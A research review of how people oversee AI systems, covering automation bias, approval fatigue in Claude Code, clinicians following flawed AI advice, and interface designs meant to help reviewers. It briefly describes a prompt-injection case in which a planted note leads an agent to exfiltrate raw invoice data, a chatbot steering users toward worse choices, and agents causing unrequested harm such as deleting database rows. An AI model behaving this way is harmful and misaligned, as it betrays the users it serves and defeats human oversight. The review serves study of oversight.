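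Participants also spent longer on the tasks they got right, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on those they got wrong, and typed for a smaller share of that time. They may have spent the pauses reading and thinking. But repairing a defect takes time, and finding one may make a reviewer feel thorough. Time and self-rated thoroughness could therefore partly result from success, which may make them less useful as early warnings. Eye movements were not a reliable sign of success, and heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

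### How long renewed attention lasts

Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that discovering an AI they relied on had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers placed visible failures among the experiment's programming tasks partly to test whether such renewed attention carries over to later work.

Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects whether the visible failure in that round came earlier or later. But the order of the tasks seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they completed one correct task in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful but that a single success may undo this.

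Only six people did the tasks in the order that produced the 9% figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. These six people also always encountered the silent defect at the end of a round, when they may have been tired or eager to finish, whereas only half of the comparison group did. The difference was statistically significant even after adjusting for task difficulty, but with only 11 attempts, a few lucky or unlucky reviews could change the result considerably.

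The size of the drop is also hard to explain by fading attention alone. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If the effect of a failure had simply worn off, the six people should have fixed about four of their 11 defects. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

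The spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues is more encouraging. Students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start were still less likely to follow one at the end, after several correct diagnoses. They had experienced the same kind of failure they later needed to catch. In the programming tasks, the visible failures were crude, such as code that returned nothing, and the automatic checks flagged them. These failures may have reminded participants that the agent could be wrong without teaching them how to find an error that passes the checks. If so, general alertness may fade faster than a specific lesson, but nobody has directly compared the two with a coding agent.

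### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers in these tasks had several minutes to examine one piece of code, whereas a reviewer who approves an agent's commands may spend a few seconds on each and see dozens in a session. The largest experiment on this kind of review appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved.

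Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software decides whether an action is safe to run without asking the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed 110.

Testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of decline, and no other experiment described here measures it over so many approvals.

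Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since the post announced that auto mode would become the default for many customers. It did not publish the commands or the number of testers behind the early and late figures. It also gave no false-alarm rates from this experiment for the testers or the software, so the figures can't show how much useful work auto mode would interrupt.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they worked in an environment built for the study and could lose nothing by approving. A tester who assumed the environment was disposable might even have recognized the danger and let the command run. A developer would probably hesitate longer before deleting her own customer database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

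The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points, not the same people as they grew tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If testers who clicked faster got through more prompts, those who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start. Randomizing the position would remove much of this problem, although some testers might still finish before a late command appeared.

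It seems more likely that many testers had stopped reading, or didn't care what happened in the test environment, than that they had sensibly adjusted to how rare the dangerous commands were. Such an adjustment is unlikely to explain the drop, because requiring more evidence before calling a command dangerous mainly affects doubtful cases, and a reviewer who reads a clearly dangerous command should need little more evidence.

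Participants in the programming experiment caught 39% of defects that took thought to find, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands that were supposed to be obvious. The groups and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but reviewers can miss even an obvious danger if they don't read the prompt. Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, though it's unclear how many of those approvals are mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its results suggest that these reviews will help more if they aren't mixed in with hundreds of routine requests.

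Shorter experiments may miss the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of email, travel and calendar tasks, handling 18 actions in about 15 minutes. That is long enough to compare ways of asking for permission, but too short to show how people respond after 50 prompts.

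### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A doctor who consults an AI usually has her own view of the case and can compare the advice with it. In two experiments, doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer, so researchers could measure how often wrong advice made their answers worse. Two others compared how well doctors did with sound advice and with flawed advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. The system used the language model Llama 4 Scout, and the researchers did not plant any of its errors.

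The advice raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But in the 48 cases where a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 31 times (65%).

Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The citations, which are supposed to make an answer easier to check, often seem to have led doctors to give up a correct one.

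That comparison has a weakness, because the researchers did not assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random. A doctor who already suspected that the AI was right may have read its sources more generously, in which case her change of mind would explain her rating, not result from it. The researchers tried to prevent this with a reminder above every rating to judge the sources separately from the answer. Outside the experiment, many doctors probably don't open the sources at all.

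*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

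Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the harm in those cases was probably greater, at about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the other three. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have scored alone. It also didn't compare trained with untrained doctors, so it shows only that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the harm.

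An earlier experiment with a simulated AI produced a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The simulated AI's suggested ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

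The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists more trusting, but every participant saw them, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. Chanda's doctors also had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. This gave them something to compare with the advice, which could explain part of the difference.

### Advice under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues had experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test, as the true share. The experts changed 38 correct assessments to incorrect ones after seeing wrong advice, and 29 incorrect ones to correct ones after seeing good advice. On average, the AI still brought their estimates closer to the true percentage. This is possible because an expert can move closer to the truth on most images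 and still cross the 25% line in the wrong direction on a few.

The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Two weeks passed between the unaided estimates and the assisted ones, and experts often give different estimates when they assess the same image twice. No group repeated the task without advice, so the experiment can't show how many reversals would have happened anyway.

In half of the assessments, a countdown gave the experts ten seconds per image. Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. The average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases per condition and widely varying errors, this difference could easily be chance.

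All the assessments together give better evidence that time pressure matters. The experts moved about 48% of the way from their own earlier estimate toward the AI's without the countdown, and about 54% with it. The difference was small but statistically significant. A pathologist in a hurry may rely on the AI a little more without making many more outright errors, provided the advice is usually good. In a hospital, time pressure also comes from a long queue of cases, which a ten-second timer on each of ten images may not imitate well.

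### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The results of these experiments use different measures, so the largest percentage does not necessarily indicate the worst reviewing.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Main failure | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Left 61% of silent defects unfixed | Improved from round one to round two |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Approved 86% of dangerous commands | Catch rate lower late in a session |
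| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | Misjudged 51% of incorrect assertions | Not measured |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Gave up 35% of correct answers when the AI was wrong | Not measured |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Wrongly reversed 7% of all assessments | Not measured |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | Scored 14 points lower with flawed advice | Not measured |

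The 35% of doctors' assessments in Chanda's experiment that were misled by the AI cannot be compared directly with the 7% for the pathology experts. The 35% counts only assessments where the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right at first, while the 7% is a share of all assessments. As a share of all assessments, the dermatology figure would be 17 out of 736, or about 2%. A hospital can use the lower figures to estimate how many patients wrong advice will affect, but it needs the 35% to judge how well its doctors resist that advice.

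The size of the measured effect also depends on what is being compared. The mammogram experiment and the trial in Pakistan compared wrong advice with correct advice, so their figures combine the harm from errors with the loss of useful help. Chanda and Rosbach compared each doctor's assisted answer with the same doctor's unaided answer, which isolates the harm better. Neither comparison applies to the two coding experiments, where reviewers had only the agent's version of the work and had to find the fault unaided.

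Planted errors can also make reviewers look worse or better than they would at work. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the cases came with flawed advice, far more than a doctor would accept from a tool she used every day. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people might miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer. But a doctor at work can check the advice by examining the patient or asking a colleague. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomized trials of doctors using language models have relied on written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations.

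### Does reviewing get worse during a session?

The experiments on doctors can show that a doctor followed wrong advice on one case, but not whether she would have resisted it an hour earlier. Only the two experiments with coding agents compare how well people detected problems at different points. Dissanayake's participants improved over six tasks, while Anthropic's testers seemed to get worse over dozens of prompts.

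The programmers had a new problem to solve each time and saw their results halfway through. Anthropic mentions no feedback to its testers, who answered one similar prompt after another. Both differences would favor the programmers, since feedback and a change of activity also helped Mackworth's volunteers. In a better test of approval fatigue, each reviewer would see several dangerous commands at random points over a full working day, mixed with harmless commands that look alarming. Researchers could then track each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate as the number of approvals grew.

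Guangrui Fan and colleagues measured fatigue directly in an experiment they presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of their paper, 60 people completed three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to three ways of using the same language model: suggestions inside the code, a chat window and structured prompting. AI help reduced workload, saved time and made the code more accurate.

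It also created extra work. Fan and colleagues estimated the effort of checking by combining several signs of trouble, including failed runs, long pauses, rewritten code and switches between activities. This "verification load" partly explained why stress and fatigue increased from task to task. But a hard problem could produce both long pauses and tiredness, so the result doesn't prove that checking caused the fatigue. The experiment took place mostly in one session, with a small follow-up the next day, and its main results concern stress, speed and the quality of the finished code. It therefore supports the claim that checking AI output can tire people, but not the other half of the argument about approval fatigue, that tired people then miss more errors.

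In a later experiment, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased the mental load on people who were trying to understand code, whether the code was long or short and whether they were experienced or not. The researchers think this happened because developers who consult an assistant still have to understand the code and must also compare the assistant's explanation with their own. One likely reason the results differ from Fan's is that Fan's participants had code to write, so the AI could do some of the work. An explanation of existing code saves less effort if the developer has to read the code anyway to check it.

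Familiarity with the programming language helped people read more efficiently without the AI, but it did not detectably reduce the extra load from the AI. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught the automation's failures easily unless they had other tasks to do at the same time. A developer who is trying to understand a program while checking an assistant's account of it is also doing two tasks at once.

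## Experiments on helping people catch AI errors

Researchers have tried to help reviewers catch more AI errors by changing when reviewers see the AI's answer, what they see with it, and what they must do before accepting it. The clearest successes came from making a particular error easy to see. Forcing reviewers to stop and think helped in only some experiments, and it may also lead them to reject more correct answers.

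### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes reviewers think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and compulsory pauses for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these features on 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. One design made people answer first, then let them change their answer after seeing the AI's. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.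 The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance (following a wrong suggestion), but people using them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, people were roughly five percentage points less accurate with the forcing designs than without them on the questions the AI got right (67% against 72%), which canceled most of the gain on the questions it got wrong.

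People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were best at resisting wrong suggestions under the designs they liked and trusted least. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work, whose rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. But the first group also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, so a manager who relied on complaints might remove the feature from the people it helps most.

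The results of other experiments on deciding first are hard to combine. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and an algorithm in an experiment by Green and Chen, and made people less likely to agree with the AI in one by Fogliato and colleagues. Less agreement is an improvement only if people disagree mainly when the AI is wrong. Deciding first doesn't remove the problem. The dermatology physicians in Chanda's experiment answered before they saw the AI's advice, and still gave up 35% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

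Hiding the AI's answer altogether can make people less accurate when the AI is right, without clearly helping them when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Some people saw its two best answers, while others worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing any AI answer. On the 46 questions the AI got right, those who saw its answers scored 25 percentage points higher. On the 76 it got wrong, the two groups did not differ detectably.

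A compromise is to show only part of the AI's explanation, so the reviewer has to work out the rest. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance less than full ones did, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) adds that people made the effort when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If that holds for reviewers, a forced pause will help least with the work they find hardest to judge.

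### Compulsory questions about a plan

Many AI tools show a plan before they start work, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Requiring them to answer questions might make them read the plan more critically.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

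The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither kind of question clearly reduced over-reliance compared with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, partly because they did not increase mental load. However, when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result for accuracy reversed, and the assumptions group's odds of judging the work correctly were less than half those of the group without questions (odds ratio 0.45).

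The two analyses had opposite results, so the experiment gives little reason to add either kind of question to a review tool. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, but their opinions were no better a guide than the analyses.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Many experiments have found that people follow wrong AI answers just as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. If so, an explanation should help only if it makes the answer much easier to check. This fits the signal detection model, in which an easier check is worth making more often.

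In one experiment, 340 participants worked on mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. In a large maze, following a highlighted line until it crosses a wall is much quicker than tracing a route. When the researchers gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions as often as they did with no explanation.

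In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so some of the earlier errors probably came from a lack of motivation.

Mazes are an unusually favorable case, because a path either crosses a wall or doesn't, and the researchers made sure that the error was visible in every wrong explanation. An AI's explanation of a diagnosis, by contrast, can be fluent and relevant but still wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), which concerns AI support for pilots, also questions how often the conditions under which explanations help occur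 in practice. It cites an experiment in which letting people interact with the explanations did not reduce over-reliance.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance. People did worse on the questions the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion in any form than if they saw none. With the suggestion alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and online workers on 76%, so relevant experience helped only somewhat. One possible reason highlighting helped with the mazes but not here is that the highlighted path showed the mistake itself, whereas a highlighted passage may only show which words influenced the AI.

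A worked example may be a better explanation for a developer than a description. In the billing task from Dissanayake and colleagues, a written claim that the code handled refunds would have taken several minutes to check. If the agent had shown the total for a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund, the programmers could have seen the mistake at a glance.

### Approval screens that show the consequence

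An action that looks harmless by itself can complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user asks an agent to send her auditor the summary totals of some invoices and nothing else. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and filename look fine, and the permission prompt doesn't show what is in the file.

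Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed a screen that connects the request to the steps that led to it. The screen quotes the user's original restriction and describes the combined effect of the steps. In this case, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen also links to the records behind that description, but the reviewer decides whether the action breaks the rule.

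They tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about dangerous requests.

| Approval screen | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| User's restriction and full log also added | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
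| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organizing it by consequence is uncertain. The adjusted rate of dangerous approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the organized screen than with the log. But when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests with each screen.

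With the consequence screen, reviewers distinguished dangerous requests from safe ones better than with the simplest screen, and their sensitivity (d') rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. They also refused more safe requests (14% instead of 8%) and rated their workload higher (43 instead of 27 on a standard scale).

Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the stakes and on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the volunteers' results still apply. Replacing the simplest screen with the consequence screen would raise the chance of stopping the dangerous request from 45% to 76%, but the team would also refuse about 58 more safe requests and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. That could be worthwhile for an agent that can send out confidential files, but probably not for one that only reads them. In practice, reviewers might do worse with either screen,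 because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Reviewers who use the screen also rely on its descriptions being accurate. The volunteers saw accurate descriptions, but in a separate test the software behind the screen missed 13 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to show reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and see whether they notice. They also cite an experiment in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence.

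### Warnings and passing tests

A tool can also warn the reviewer that its answer may be wrong. One comparison design in the meal experiment showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but this did no better than showing the explanation alone. A confidence figure gives people a reason to check an answer but doesn't show which part of it might be wrong.

Warnings about specific messages worked better in *AI Watchdog*. In the experiment, 150 people made choices with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example toward a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. For some of them, a second AI monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation. People followed 72% of the chatbot's steered recommendations without warnings and 54% with warnings they could dismiss. The share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%.

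People who had to pause and write a reply to the warning followed 63% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning or with the simpler warning. People who were briefed beforehand followed about 60%, also not significantly different from the rate with no warning. The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies.

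The warnings changed people's choices but did not make them better at identifying manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. A reviewer who depends on such warnings is therefore vulnerable whenever the monitor misses manipulation. In this experiment, the monitor's judgments matched the researchers' script only about 80% of the time.

A list of passing tests can mislead a developer by giving her a reason not to look for errors. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume code is correct if it passes its tests. A tool could instead display a statement of what the tests leave out, for example that they cover charges but not refunds. Experiments that compare reviewers with and without such a statement are hard to find. The programmers in Dissanayake's study all read a general warning that the checks covered only basic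 functionality, and they still left 61% of the silent defects unfixed. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little, but it was not enough. With a more specific statement, a developer would at least know what to test next.

### Training, feedback and how long the effects last

In experiments with older automation, letting people experience a machine's failures made them better at catching similar ones. The evidence from people who work with AI is weaker, because all of Dissanayake's programmers received feedback and all of the doctors in Pakistan had AI training. Researchers could measure the effect of feedback or training by giving it to a random half of the participants.

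In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognize their own fatigue, rotating them to protect their attention, and adding friction at important moments. The paper doesn't test these measures. Forced pauses have had mixed results, which is a reason to try out any added friction before imposing it on a whole team.

A remedy that works at first could weaken with repetition. De Jong warns that people may learn to answer a reflective question without thinking, as they learn to dismiss familiar computer warnings. Varying the prompt might slow this. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated less to security warnings whose appearance kept changing. But a developer who notices a changed prompt still has to work out whether the command is safe.

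The experiments with meals, mazes, plans and approval screens can't show how long their effects last. Their sessions took between 15 minutes and an hour, and none reported retesting participants days or weeks later. De Jong notes that most research on reflective prompts has the same limitation. Some studies have followed AI users for longer. In one, logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time although they recognized its imperfections. But these studies track trust and reliance, not whether a remedy keeps working.

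Longer tests are feasible. A 2018 study by Vance and colleagues tracked habituation to security warnings over time and included field experiments. A similar study of AI review could randomly assign some reviewers to a forced pause for a month and plant errors in the first and last weeks. It would also need to count how many sound items reviewers rejected and how often they tried to avoid the pause. De Jong also warns that someone who reflects only when a tool tells her to may never form the habit, so the study could also check how people review after the pause is removed.

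## Evidence from workplaces: approval logs, interviews and incidents

Most experiments on AI review end within an hour or two, but people who use AI at work leave records that cover months. The fullest records come from Anthropic, which publishes figures on how users approve, refuse and interrupt its coding agent's actions. The figures show that users approve almost every command but reject many plans.

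### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. In figures Anthropic published in August, the approval rate was 97%, so the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

Users may have grown less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer requests that needed refusing. In an interview published on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic's Cat Wu recalled reading every prompt "extremely carefully" when Claude Code first came out, and often refusing because the agent had not checked some file. She delegated more with each new model. The number of users was also growing quickly in early 2026, so the two figures come partly from different people.

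A high approval rate can be correct. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of requests. In the signal detection example, the reviewer who followed the best rule at that error rate approved almost 97%, the same share as Claude Code's users. If users refuse 30 requests in 1,000 and only one is dangerous, at least 29 of the refused requests are harmless. Users may have refused those because they wanted the agent to do something else.

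Many approval requests need no thought. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes how Claude Code interrupted him during a software release to ask, for the fourteenth time, whether it could run a command that reads logs. He had already approved the command several times in the same session. Each request made him stop, judge the command again and find his place in the release. All fourteen approvals were probably right, but they took his attention away from a release in which a mistake could have affected his users.

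The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is a better reason for concern than the approval rate, because most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, 13 times the rate for single commands. Users can compare the approach in a plan with what they wanted, whereas a command may mean little without the steps around it. Plans also arrive less often and are easy to change because the agent has not started work.

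These differences suggest that attention depends on the unit of review, and that people who seem inattentive when approving commands may pay attention to a larger decision. But a developer might reject a sound plan because she prefers another design or has just remembered a requirement. People may also ask for plans mainly on difficult tasks, where the agent is more likely to make mistakes. The 39% is therefore good evidence that users engage with plans, but not that they catch more errors in them.

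Some developers say they would rather review larger units. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Checking in at milestones could help with both worries if people use the time to read more closely, but some harm may be done before the agent reaches a milestone.

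### Standing rules

A user who tires of repeated approval requests can write a rule that approves all similar commands in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

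A narrow rule can reflect good calibration. The developer who kept approving the same log-reading command had judged it safe many times, and a rule would only have recorded his decision. But most rules people write are much broader. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a program such as Python, which can then do almost anything. If these are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission.

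A developer might write the rule "allow Python" after approving 20 harmless test scripts, though the rule covers far more than the kind of script she reviewed. The twenty-first script could then delete her files without her seeing an approval request.

Other users have removed the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 97% figure excludes actions that ran this way, so it understates how much of the agent's work goes ahead without human review. "Don't ask again" rules probably also remove the most routine requests, leaving more unusual ones that we would expect people to refuse more often. The agent's good behavior alone is therefore a slightly less likely explanation for the fall in refusals between March and August.

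Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so later approval rates will be even harder to compare with these. The people who still answer prompts by hand will increasingly be those who chose to, and they may be more careful than the average user was in 2026.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic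 tested.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose manual approval and auto mode are each used in 10,000 sessions, five of which cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 80 manual sessions and 210 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both methods are equally safe. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so they may contain more harmless actions that look alarming enough to flag.

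Users also choose how to approve actions. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command because a mistake could do serious damage, while someone building a prototype may use auto mode and leave the decisions to the software. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm than auto sessions, even if the person's review prevented some of it. Careful people may also make the opposite choice and use auto mode because they distrust their own attention.

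Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind either percentage. It also doesn't say whether a person saw and approved each harmful action in the manual group, or whether some ran under a standing rule. The comparison shows that serious, unrequested harm occurs in sessions where a person is supposed to approve each action, but it is weak evidence about how much safer one method is than the other.

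### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops.

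Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach could be better oversight than approving everything, as long as they are watching and notice problems before the harm is done.

However, interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. When Anthropic had its model classify the reasons for them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, also stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupt about four more times in every 100 turns, which makes up for only a small part of the checking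 they gave up.

The figures may also compare different kinds of people. They cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. To separate the effects of experience and personality, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their first session onward.

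Records from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models suggest a similar problem with complex work. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so human involvement is lowest on the tasks where a reviewer might expect the most errors. However, only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, so a person who reviewed just those would check about one action in 125. An AI model made these classifications too, and it could not see everything the companies did with the results.

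### Shortcuts that developers describe

Logs record what people clicked but not why. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Nearly all of them used coding agents several times a week. They put much of their effort into work before the agent started, such as listing things it must never delete, breaking tasks into small pieces and drafting a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and when they talked about oversight, they mostly described checking the finished code.

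That check is often harder for developers than reviewing a colleague's work or their own. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code because they had not written it. Others felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent may change something else when it fixes a problem.

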